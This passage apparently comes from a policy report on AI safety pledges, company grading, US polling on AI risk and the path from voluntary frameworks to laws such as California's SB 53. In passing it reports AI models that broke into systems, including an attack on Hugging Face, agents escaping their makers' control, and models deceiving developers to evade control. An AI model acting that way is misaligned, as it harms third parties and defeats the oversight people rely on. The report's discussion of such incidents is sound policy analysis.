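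The pause pledges are another reason to doubt that public attention makes companies keep their promises. Companies weakened these pledges even though they were among the best-known promises in the field. But perhaps hardly anyone outside the field had heard of them. A proper test would count news stories about each promise before the company had to keep it, and compare promises that were about equally hard for the same company to keep.

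### Does being graded change conduct?

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. As evidence, he said more than half of them had taken part in the latest survey, after little or no interest at first. Five of the nine replied in 2026: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. Tegmark has an obvious interest in the survey being seen as influential, and he gave Axios no example of a decision that had changed. For the first time, however, xAI did not reply, in the same edition in which it fell from fourth place to seventh.

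The survey can bring out useful information even if it doesn't change what companies do. OpenAI's response, for instance, revealed that the company had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident, which readers could not have learned from its framework. Less than two months later, the public learned that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. There is no sign that the disclosure led OpenAI to adopt a stricter rule before the attack.

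The grades don't suggest much improvement. Of the eight companies also graded in the previous edition, from winter 2025, only Meta did better, while three stayed the same and four did worse. This is weak evidence against grading having an effect, because the institute had added a reviewer and two indicators, and the companies might have done even worse without grading. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies may respond to grading with impressive promises made mainly for their reputation, which would raise their scores without making anyone safer.

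Five companies published fuller frameworks before the Summer 2026 index, but the Future of Life Institute notes that they did so as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The European Union's code of practice calls for measurable risk levels, as the institute does. In December 2025, Anthropic wrote a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" describing how it reports incidents under both sets of rules. A bad grade from the institute carries no fine, so the law is the more likely reason for the fuller frameworks, although the grades may have helped staff decide what to include.

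Better evidence would be a change that the institute had recommended and no law required, made soon after the grades came out. The one candidate is a promise Google and Meta made to the White House in September to hire outside auditors. In July the institute had urged Google DeepMind to establish an independent audit and Meta to set up auditing for its framework. But the summer's break-ins became public between July and September, and Nvidia, which the index does not grade, made the same promise on the same day as Google and Meta.

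## Surveys and experiments on the public

A safety commitment can help a company that barely keeps it, because people who hear about it may stop asking for a law. Researchers can test this by telling some people about a commitment, telling others nothing, and asking both groups how much regulation they want. Because people are assigned to the groups at random, a clear difference between the groups' answers very likely comes from the commitment. The same method can show whether headlines about one danger make people care less about another.

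### Does a pledge lower demand for a law?

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, by the Stanford researchers Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz, reports experiments on how voters, activists and government officials respond to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. The conservation group Audubon helped the researchers reach activists. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined.

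The results for activists and officials are more striking than those for voters. Activists would have to campaign for a law and officials would have to write it, and both should be harder to impress with a modest programme than people who rarely think about the subject. But answering a survey doesn't commit anyone to act accordingly, so an activist who tells a researcher that a programme makes a law less urgent may still join the next campaign for one.

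The effect of full participation makes sense because a law can force reluctant companies to do what others do willingly, so it adds less when every company has already joined. By this reasoning, the Joint Commitment of September 2026, which Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, should weaken demand for a law less than an agreement covering every large AI company would.

#### When critics answer

Critics usually dispute what companies say about their pledges. Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, tested the effect of this criticism in a survey of 2,112 Swiss adults in late 2019. One group read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. Others read about the voluntary efforts of either supermarkets or car importers. The supermarkets, for example, promised to cut plastic packaging by at least 12,000 tonnes by the end of 2020. The remaining groups read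 one of the same company texts, followed by a mock magazine excerpt accusing the companies of greenwashing. The supermarket version argued that disposable paper products were no better for the environment than plastic ones.

The accusation made people think the companies' measures were less effective, but it hardly affected what they wanted the government to do. People who read it rated the measures' effectiveness 0.68 points lower on a seven-point scale than people who read the neutral text. Support for a law to drastically reduce disposable products, or petrol and diesel cars, did not change significantly. Support for making companies report on their progress was 0.16 points higher than among people who had read only the pledge, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

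Kolcava offers several explanations. Many people already favoured a law on disposable products, so their support had little room to rise. The accusation against supermarkets also made people feel more responsible as consumers. Someone who decides that supermarkets won't solve the problem can buy fewer packaged sandwiches. Consumers can do less about the dangers of AI, since switching to another chatbot won't stop an AI agent from breaking into a hospital's computers. Criticism of AI companies' pledges might therefore increase demand for a law more than criticism of supermarkets did in Switzerland.

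The effects also seemed to depend on politics. People on the left became less supportive of regulation after reading about the pledge, as Malhotra and colleagues would predict, and the accusation did not raise their support above that of people who read the neutral text. On the right, the pledge did not reduce support, and the pledge and accusation together tended to increase it. These comparisons are only suggestive, because people on the left and right differ in many other ways.

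#### The closest study on AI

Nobody appears to have published an AI version of either experiment. In the closest study, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of imaginary regulatory proposals. Each proposal put safety or innovation first, gave authority to governments or technology companies, and was national or international.

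People in seven countries chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. They also preferred government authority to self-regulation, but only by about 3 points. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation, and across the seven countries people had no clear preference between the two when the proposal concerned AI at work. People rated even the less popular options above the middle of the scale, so many apparently find self-regulation acceptable if the alternative is nothing.

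Lundgren and Tallberg did not test whether news of a pledge changes these preferences, but one of their results suggests the effect might be small. People who trusted technology companies wanted AI regulated about as much as people who didn't. If a pledge reduces demand for a law mainly by increasing trust in the company, AI companies may gain little from it. However, this result compares different people, so it doesn't show how a person's views would change if their trust increased. A pledge could also work in another way, for instance by making the problem seem solved.

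### Do headlines about extinction crowd out other worries?

Some critics of AI companies argue that talk of human extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. Participants in the first and third experiments were all American, and those in the second were split equally between Americans and Britons.

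The researchers took real headlines and opening lines about AI and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the items would differ in content but not in writing quality. One group saw five items about existential threats, another saw five about immediate dangers, a third saw five about benefits, and a control group saw none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were, or how serious they would be, although not every experiment included all three ratings.

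The table shows the effect of the existential headlines. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran.

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | Not measured | +0.25* |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | Not measured | +0.12 |
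| Immediate harm is likely (1 to 10) | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harm would be serious (1 to 10) | Not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people take existential danger somewhat more seriously. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, the figures in the other three rows should be negative, but only one of the six is. In the first experiment, reading about extinction even made people think AI was more capable of immediate harm, perhaps because bad news about a technology affects everything people believe about it.

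The fall of 0.42 only narrowly missed significance after the correction, but it is probably due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so three or four would be expected to look significant before correction even if the headlines had no effect. The third experiment was larger and found no such fall, but it included no Britons, so it can't rule out that the headlines affected them differently.

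In every group, people considered immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses more likely than existential ones. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which takes the perspective of campaigners who want to mobilise the public, reached a compatible conclusion. It reports tests of messages on 1,063 people and argues that concern rises when messages deal with nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, while warnings of extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation.

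#### One exposure and months of coverage

People in these experiments read for a few minutes and answered questions right away, so the results don't show whether the effect lasts a week or whether a hundred headlines have more effect than five. Repetition might deepen people's worry, or it might bore them, as Downs thought it eventually would.

By February 2024, Americans had been reading about ChatGPT for over a year, and many had presumably seen the statement on extinction that AI companies' leaders signed in 2023. The experiments therefore measured the effect of five more headlines on people who had already seen many. If extinction stories had distracted people in 2023, everyone in the experiments, including the control group, might already have been distracted.

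The experiments also didn't make participants choose between worries, since they could rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten. But a newspaper has limited space, and a story about extinction may replace one about a biased hiring program. McCombs and Shaw's work on agenda-setting suggests that readers would then consider bias less important, even if the extinction stories themselves didn't change their opinion of it. Lawmakers and funders also have limited time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human-like, likewise concludes that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but doesn't show what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

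Experiments on pledges share most of these limits. A Swiss shopper who reads one paragraph about packaging in a survey is in a very different position from an American who has heard AI companies make promises for years and seen them withdraw some.

### How concern moved in 2026

Polls can measure concern after months of real coverage, but pollsters have to repeat the same question to show whether concern has changed, preferably before and after the events that might have changed it. Here, those events were the break-ins by AI models that companies began disclosing in July 2026, and the calls for a slower pace in September.

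The news agency Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos have asked Americans since March whether AI is having a positive or negative effect on society. According to *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), 39 percent said negative in a poll that ended on 20 September, up from 36 percent in August and the highest figure so far. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If August's was similar, the rise is within the margin of error for the difference between the two polls, which is about 4 points. The August poll also came after OpenAI's disclosure, so comparing it with September's would miss any jump in late July. Still, the figure was lower than September's in every poll taken before the disclosures.

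In March and again in September, Quinnipiac University asked the more personal question of whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 53 percent said more harm, which the university described as little changed from March. The two results are compatible, since someone may conclude from the news that AI is bad for society without expecting a rogue agent to affect their own day.

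YouGov, which surveys Americans for *The Economist*, polled them about AI before the break-ins. In March, 47 percent expected AI's effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative, and 16 percent expected them to be positive (YouGov 2026). In May, 71 percent thought AI was developing too fast. YouGov's September poll, published as *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), showed a clear increase in concern. In it, 53 percent of Democrats but only 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Concern about the risks may have risen faster than the belief that AI is harmful overall, since people can expect large benefits and still worry about an accident.

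Concern had also been rising before the summer of 2026. YouGov found that more Americans feared AI would end the human race later in 2025 than in March of that year. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reported that the share of respondents who said AI made them angry rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026. Part of any increase between spring and September would therefore probably have happened without the break-ins.

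The rise looks less dramatic over a longer period. In an annual survey with Bentley University, Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023, the first full year of ChatGPT, to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026.

Public attention seems to have risen more than public concern. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 percent said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight, a large share for a story about corporate policy. The share who thought AI was bad for society rose by only three points in a month. One possible reason is that many people dislike AI because of its effect on jobs, which is unrelated to a break-in at a company that hosts AI models. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, link growing concern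 among young Americans to a fear that AI will take jobs.

### How wording changes the result

Comparing different pollsters' figures can suggest a trend where there is none. In YouGov's May poll, 71 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 64 percent in an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, reported in Ortutay and Sanders (2026), *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. This difference does not show that people became less worried after the summer's break-ins, because the two organisations recruit respondents differently. Their polls also differed on the share who thought AI was developing too slowly, which was 2 percent in YouGov's poll and 8 percent in AP-NORC's.

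Pollsters also ask about speed in quite different ways:

| Poll in 2026 | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, May | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 71% too fast |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac, September | Which of four courses should AI companies take? | 47% slow down, 30% stop until safety can be evaluated |
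| AP-NORC, October | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast |

In Quinnipiac's poll, 77 percent wanted companies to slow down or stop. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll released within ten days of it, 55 percent said a slowdown would be good, and nearly a third called it neither good nor bad. Quinnipiac instead asked people to choose a course of action and gave safety as a reason for the most drastic option.

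Wording matters even more in questions about extinction. Quinnipiac found that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". In March, 41 percent told YouGov they were concerned that a technology "will cause" the end of the human race. Quinnipiac's question was about a threat that might arise, which is easy to worry about a little, while YouGov's was about an outcome. YouGov's question also covered any technology and came before the break-ins, so the 32-point gap can't be attributed to wording alone, but it doesn't measure how much concern rose over the summer.

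Even fewer people expect AI to cause human extinction. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken in late May and early June, in which 27 percent said this was likely. Only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. These answers seem inconsistent if people mean what they say. Perhaps they think extinction is far off or that politicians can't prevent it, or perhaps they chose "likely" without much thought. A company trying to judge how much of a threat voters pose would learn more from the 6 percent figure than from Quinnipiac's 73 percent.

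#### What the question offers instead

Support for a rule also depends on the alternative offered. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9 percent were opposed. The question left out other drawbacks, such as higher prices or falling behind China, and few people would object to the words "independent" or "safety". When Rutgers asked people to choose between strict regulation because of AI's risks and minimal regulation to promote innovation, 59 percent chose strict regulation and 25 percent chose minimal. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that did raise foreign competition, 73 percent put safe development ahead of keeping a lead over other countries.

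In *The AI Safety Majority*, the advocacy group AI Policy Institute asked voters about banning a local data centre. When the centre would operate without any AI-specific rules, 57 percent wanted a ban, but only 38 percent did when the alternative was a data centre with mandatory safeguards. This resembles Malhotra and colleagues' finding that milder measures reduce demand for stricter ones, except that these safeguards would be compulsory.

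The same group found that voters preferred required safety reviews to voluntary ones by 65 to 22 percent, and government-led standards to company-led ones by 62 to 24 percent. These gaps are far wider than the 3 points in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment. The group surveyed only Americans and has an interest in showing support for regulation, but the question format probably matters too. The survey asked about each choice on its own, while people in the experiment had to weigh who was in charge against whether a proposal put safety first, and safety mattered more to them.

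People may see AI as the responsibility of both companies and governments. In a May poll reported by Balara (2026) for Fox News, voters could assign a great deal of responsibility to both. Slightly more than half assigned that much to the technology industry and about half to the federal government, while 77 percent called federal action on AI rules extremely or very urgent.

### Welcoming a promise from a company one distrusts

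In August 2023, a month after seven companies made the first large set of AI pledges at the White House, Ipsos published *Are the latest AI safeguards enough?*. It found that most Americans supported the commitments and thought they made a good future with AI more likely. But they did not trust technology companies to develop AI responsibly. Most wanted the agreements to be more than voluntary, even though they also distrusted the federal government to regulate AI.

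These opinions are consistent, since a customer can be glad that a restaurant promises to wash its kitchen and still want a health inspector to visit. Someone with this attitude sees a pledge as a minimum to build on, and Kolcava suggests that some Swiss respondents on the right may have seen it the same way.

Distrust of AI companies was still widespread in 2026. In September, 74 percent of respondents told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, and 73 percent told Reuters/Ipsos that the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. In June, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 43 percent thought rules proposed by AI companies were mainly designed to benefit the companies, 9 percent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public, and a third weren't sure.

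#### Do the polls fit the experiments?

The polls fit Hoes and Gilardi's results fairly well. After a summer of stories about AI agents escaping their makers' control, 52 percent told Quinnipiac they were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33 percent about AI agents doing harm on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found a similar ranking of the two concerns in September. In October, about eight in ten Americans told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. If those stories had crowded out worries about jobs, fewer people should have rated protecting workers so highly. Without an earlier poll that asked the same question, though, a smaller shift could have gone unnoticed.

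The polls are harder to reconcile with the finding that pledges reduce demand for a law. By March 2026 AI companies had been making safety commitments for years, and 59 percent of Americans still wanted AI to be much more regulated, according to YouGov's *Industry Regulation* (2026). Cryptocurrency came second of the 45 industries in the survey, with 44 percent. Pledges have clearly not satisfied the public. But Malhotra and colleagues compared people who did and didn't hear about a programme, and no poll shows whether more Americans would want regulation if AI companies had promised nothing.

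Many Americans may also be unaware of the pledges or not believe them. Kolcava found that an accusation of greenwashing made a pledge seem less effective, and AI companies have faced many similar accusations. Because 86 percent of people already support safety standards, further criticism can hardly raise support, but a convincing pledge could still lower it.

A pollster could test this cheaply by telling a random third of respondents about the Joint Commitment, another third about the commitment and its lack of penalties, and the rest nothing, then asking everyone whether AI needs a law.

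## How talk of danger enters the policy debate

A safety pledge can only change how much voters want a law, but lawmakers can accept the pledge and drop the law, or write the pledge into law so that every company has to keep it. American politicians have done both with AI, and companies have lobbied for each.

### Pledges in place of a law

President Trump accepted the Joint Commitment in September 2026 while opposing federal legislation, so for now companies have a pledge to keep but no federal law to follow. Companies had proposed voluntary commitments in place of regulation before. In March 2025 OpenAI suggested that developers who joined a voluntary partnership with the federal government should be exempt from state AI laws. That August it asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to treat a developer as complying with the state's rules if it had signed the European Union's voluntary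 code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. In the model by Maxwell and colleagues, an industry that forestalls regulation has to keep citizens content, because they can still organise for a law later. OpenAI wanted firmer protection, through a legal exemption that would last even if citizens became unhappy.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* attributes federal resistance to state AI rules to worries about overregulation, so companies' pledges probably didn't cause the Trump administration's opposition to AI laws. A new sign of danger did lead officials to take AI's risks more seriously, after months of dismissing the idea that it threatened national security. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the shift to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability. But officials still preferred voluntary measures, and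 the president's order in June only invited companies to submit their models for examination.

Pledges can also help people who want a law, because a company that has promised to let auditors in can hardly argue that audits are impossible. On 16 September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and a coalition of other groups wrote to the Senate's leaders to ask for safety standards set by the government and compulsory independent audits (ARI, 2026). They called the companies' recent promises of transparency a step forward but complained that the promises "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

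### How company policies became California law

In 2023 OpenAI publicly favoured a licensing system for the most powerful models. Lawmakers have since moved towards requiring developers to publish safety frameworks, a milder idea that CSIS calls an emerging consensus. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already written such frameworks voluntarily. California made them a legal requirement in 2025, after a broader bill failed.

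State senator Scott Wiener introduced the broader bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, and OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for amendments and got many of them. The legislature dropped a planned state agency for frontier models and mostly limited fines to cases where a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat. Anthropic then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that the company wasn't certain of this.

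Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described his part in shaping the bill in a post on 7 December 2026. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), Amodei had concluded that a veto was almost certain unless at least one large AI company was neutral. He drafted several alternative structures for the bill, discussed them with its sponsor, wrote most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments, and telephoned Governor Newsom. If this account is right, Anthropic weakened the bill partly to prevent a veto. Newsom vetoed it anyway on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out models for their cost and size, regardless of whether they were used for anything risky.

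Newsom then asked a group of experts to propose something better. In June 2025 they recommended more transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener had already introduced SB 53, a narrower bill mainly about whistleblowers, and he expanded it along these lines. Anthropic endorsed the bill that September, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
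|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those spending over $100 million to train a model above a set size | Those training a model above the same size, with most duties only for companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or $500 million of damage, and withhold models that pose an unreasonable risk of either | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
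| Ability to shut a model down | Required before training | Not required |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | Not required |
| Reporting incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 makes voluntary safety promises binding. Before the law, a company that broke its safety framework risked only its reputation. Now a large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks, what thresholds it uses and what it does when a model reaches them. If it makes an important change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which is close to the public record of changes that Stelling and colleagues wanted. If it breaks the framework or lies about complying, the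 state's attorney general can sue.

The fines are small for companies of this size. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, SB 1047 would have allowed a $10 million fine for a first violation, ten times the maximum under SB 53. More importantly, SB 53 lets developers set their own thresholds, so a company can comply by following a vague framework. It may even have reason to promise less than before, because a precise promise is now easier to sue over. Anthropic keeps its legal compliance framework separate from its responsible scaling policy, and eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, it dropped the policy's promise to pause.

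The reporting duty also has a gap. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, explains that SB 53 and a similar New York law generally count an event as a critical incident only if it caused actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. The laws make an exception for models that deceive their developers to evade control. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it's unclear whether a developer would have to report a similar one.

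The lighter burden on companies is a better explanation than greater public concern for why SB 53 succeeded where SB 1047 had failed. Most of the leading developers had already published frameworks, and these earlier promises made the law easy to obey and harder to oppose. Greater public concern can't easily explain the difference, since the share of Americans in Gallup's survey who thought AI did more harm than good fell between 2023 and 2025.

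Other legislatures then borrowed the idea. New York passed the RAISE Act in 2025, and Illinois followed with SB 315. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. According to ArcaMax, it too would require developers with over $500 million in revenue to publish frameworks. Its definition of a critical incident went further than the state laws because, according to FPF, it could include events that caused no harm.

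#### A faster example

A promise Anthropic made in September 2026 reached Congress quickly. On 12 September, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators lasting access to the company. The next day, Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and argued that a law should require them everywhere (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). By early December, he had introduced a bill that relies on independent organisations to check models.

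Schiff cited warnings from experts and industry executives as his reason to act, and he welcomed the companies' calls for regulation. Amodei's essay explains at most part of this push for regulation, because Schiff wrote that he had been hearing about an existential threat for years, and Obernolte and Trahan had already proposed independent audits.

### How the danger in view shapes the remedy

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has sponsored bills about four different dangers from AI. Because the politician and the technology are the same in each case, comparing the bills shows what difference the framing makes.

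| Danger | Introduced | What the bill would do |
|---|---|---|
| Competition from China | January 2025 | Ban AI imports from China and AI exports to it |
| Catastrophe | September 2025 | Stop companies from releasing advanced models outside an Energy Department testing programme |
| Harm to children | October 2025 | Ban AI companions for minors |
| Lost jobs | November 2025 | Make large companies report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department |

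The description of the China bill comes from Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). A model that met every requirement in one of these bills could still violate the other three. Hawley's partners also varied by bill. Democrat Richard Blumenthal joined the bills on catastrophe and children, and Democrat Mark Warner joined the one on jobs.

The framing also affects which parts of government get involved. In July 2026, Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, proposed an "AI kill switch" bill to prevent "catastrophic harm". The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The Great American AI Act dealt with some of the same dangers, but mostly through published frameworks and reports. People who agree that the danger is catastrophe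 can still disagree widely about the remedy.

When the concern is China, the hearings move to committees on foreign affairs, intelligence and export controls. In the first week of December 2026, members of both parties asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whether a customer had diverted Nvidia chips to China. Huang said he had been unaware of it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that lawmakers had scheduled a House Intelligence briefing and called the commerce secretary before the Senate Banking Committee. These hearings were about where chips go and had little to do with whether AI models were safe.

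Concern about China can also weaken safety rules. Berkowitz reports that David Sacks and other influential people in Silicon Valley answered the September call for a slower pace by arguing that China would catch up. A politician who accepts this argument can support strict limits on exporting chips while opposing any limit on American models.

The parties tend to agree on child safety, at least on narrow bills. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* describes a House subcommittee advancing more than a dozen bills on online harm to children, some about chatbots. Broader bills divided the parties over enforcement and whether a national law should override state laws (federal preemption).

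Concern for children has also influenced bills about catastrophe. When the Great American AI Act appeared in June 2026, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its attention to catastrophic risk but opposed its preemption of state laws, which he said did far more for child safety. In late July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill that would have left state child-safety laws alone. Steinhauser's objection may have contributed, but Bullock and others had attacked the preemption for different reasons. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) also lists industry and labour groups among the draft's opponents.

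Sponsors often mention several dangers at once to keep a coalition together. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Obernolte promising that the narrower bill would protect Americans from catastrophe, give companies clear rules and keep the country ahead in AI. Warner's package of July 2026 combined safety tests before release with rules for data centres and a fund for displaced workers, according to *The Framework Podcast 07.28.2026* (2026). The coalition that wrote to the Senate in September included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, which have little in common apart from wanting binding rules.

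The influence of framing is easy to overestimate. Members of Congress tend to write bills that their own committees will handle, so the committee may determine the framing. A bill's route through Congress can also matter more than its subject. The AI measures that did pass in December 2025 were in the defence act, which Congress passes every year regardless of public concerns.

### Who gains when companies warn about AI

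Some of the most prominent warnings about AI come from the companies that sell it. Critics explain this in three main ways, each of which requires different evidence.

#### Advertising

When a company warns that its product is dangerous, it also makes the product sound powerful. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of a text generator called GPT-2, citing the risk of misuse. Critics called this a publicity stunt, and the company released the full version that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. In announcing Mythos in 2026, Anthropic likewise told potential customers, as well as officials, that it had an exceptionally capable model.

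Defenders reply that many of the warnings are older than the products. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Scientists with no AI company to promote share the concern. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer, advised people who prioritise safety to leave frontier AI companies.

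These facts are good evidence that the danger is more than a marketing invention, but weaker evidence about the motive behind any particular announcement, because a company can sincerely believe a warning and still time it for a product launch.

#### Distraction

Critics also say that warnings about extinction draw attention away from the harm AI already does. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, write that this dispute is several years old but became more prominent with media attention and open letters, including the 2023 letter that called for a six-month pause. Critics of the letter said it focused on speculative dangers and ignored people already hurt by biased or exploitative systems. They also accused people worried about extinction of diverting money and regulators' time. Some of those accused deny that they get more than their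 share of resources, and add that working only on present harms would be futile in the face of a far larger disaster.

Bristow and colleagues think this picture of two hostile camps is a caricature, partly because people in both camps support many of the same policies. Hoes and Gilardi found no sign that extinction headlines distract individual readers. But lawmakers have limited time, so the legislative record is a better test of whether talk of extinction distracts them.

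California's record is mixed. In the autumn of 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, which addresses catastrophic risks, and two weeks later a law on companion chatbots meant to protect children, so the legislature had time for both issues. But on the day he signed the chatbot law, he vetoed a bill that would have required human oversight when employers use software to discipline or fire people. The legislature had found time to pass that bill too, so business opposition explains the veto at least as well as distraction does.

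#### Regulatory capture

The third criticism is that companies want rules that will burden their rivals, a form of regulatory capture. Sacks accused Anthropic of this in 2025, when he was Trump's AI adviser, and raised the same suspicion about the call for a slower pace in September 2026. 凤凰网 reported that after Amodei's post in December, critics on social media accused him of wanting harsh rules to suppress open models that compete with Anthropic's.

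A start-up with $50 million in revenue is exempt from most of SB 53's duties, while Anthropic must meet all of them, so the law gives little support to the idea that safety rules mainly hurt small competitors. But rules can favour one large company over another. Anthropic's framework scored highest in the grading by Stelling and colleagues, so a law demanding better frameworks would probably cost Anthropic less than its competitors. DuPont was in a similar position when it supported the phase-out of CFCs, and the ozone layer still benefited, so a company's motive doesn't determine whether a rule is good.

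### What the companies lobbied for

#### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 *Politico* published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The government probably could not have blocked a model likely to repeat the attack on Hugging Face, because that attack did limited damage.

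The Commerce Department would also have had to persuade a federal court to block a model. The court would have weighed the harm that blocking it would do to the developer, its users and the public. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft didn't tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

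Outside evaluators would have checked each company's models, but the evaluators could have certified themselves and been paid by the companies. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Commerce Department could never have set standards for the evaluators. In the chemical industry, auditors who had no emissions standard had no discernible effect on emissions.

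The draft would have overridden the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier AI and prevented state courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Hashim argues that this might have made a dangerous model even harder to stop. He also says the draft's provisions on security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research were better than those of its main rival.

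Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended Anthropic's draft bill in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said that congressional offices had asked to see Anthropic's ideas in legislative language, that the damage thresholds came from California law, and that courts should guard against abuse of a power as great as halting a model. He compared the procedure to emergency action on workplace hazards. Mowshowitz replied that workplace hazards are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI might be irreversible. He added that even for workplaces, the government can get a temporary order without warning the company first. Mowshowitz wants the government to be able to block a model at once and argue in court afterwards.

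Cimino's concern about abuse has some merit. Hashim, who is highly critical of the draft, says "a capricious executive branch" has targeted Anthropic. A court hearing would protect any developer from an official with a grudge, but it would also protect one whose model really was dangerous.

Anthropic promised to rewrite the preemption section. In December Amodei called its wording too broad and took responsibility for it, but said he had never read the draft because it wasn't a serious attempt to pass a bill. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), he also said his team had done more than it was meant to.

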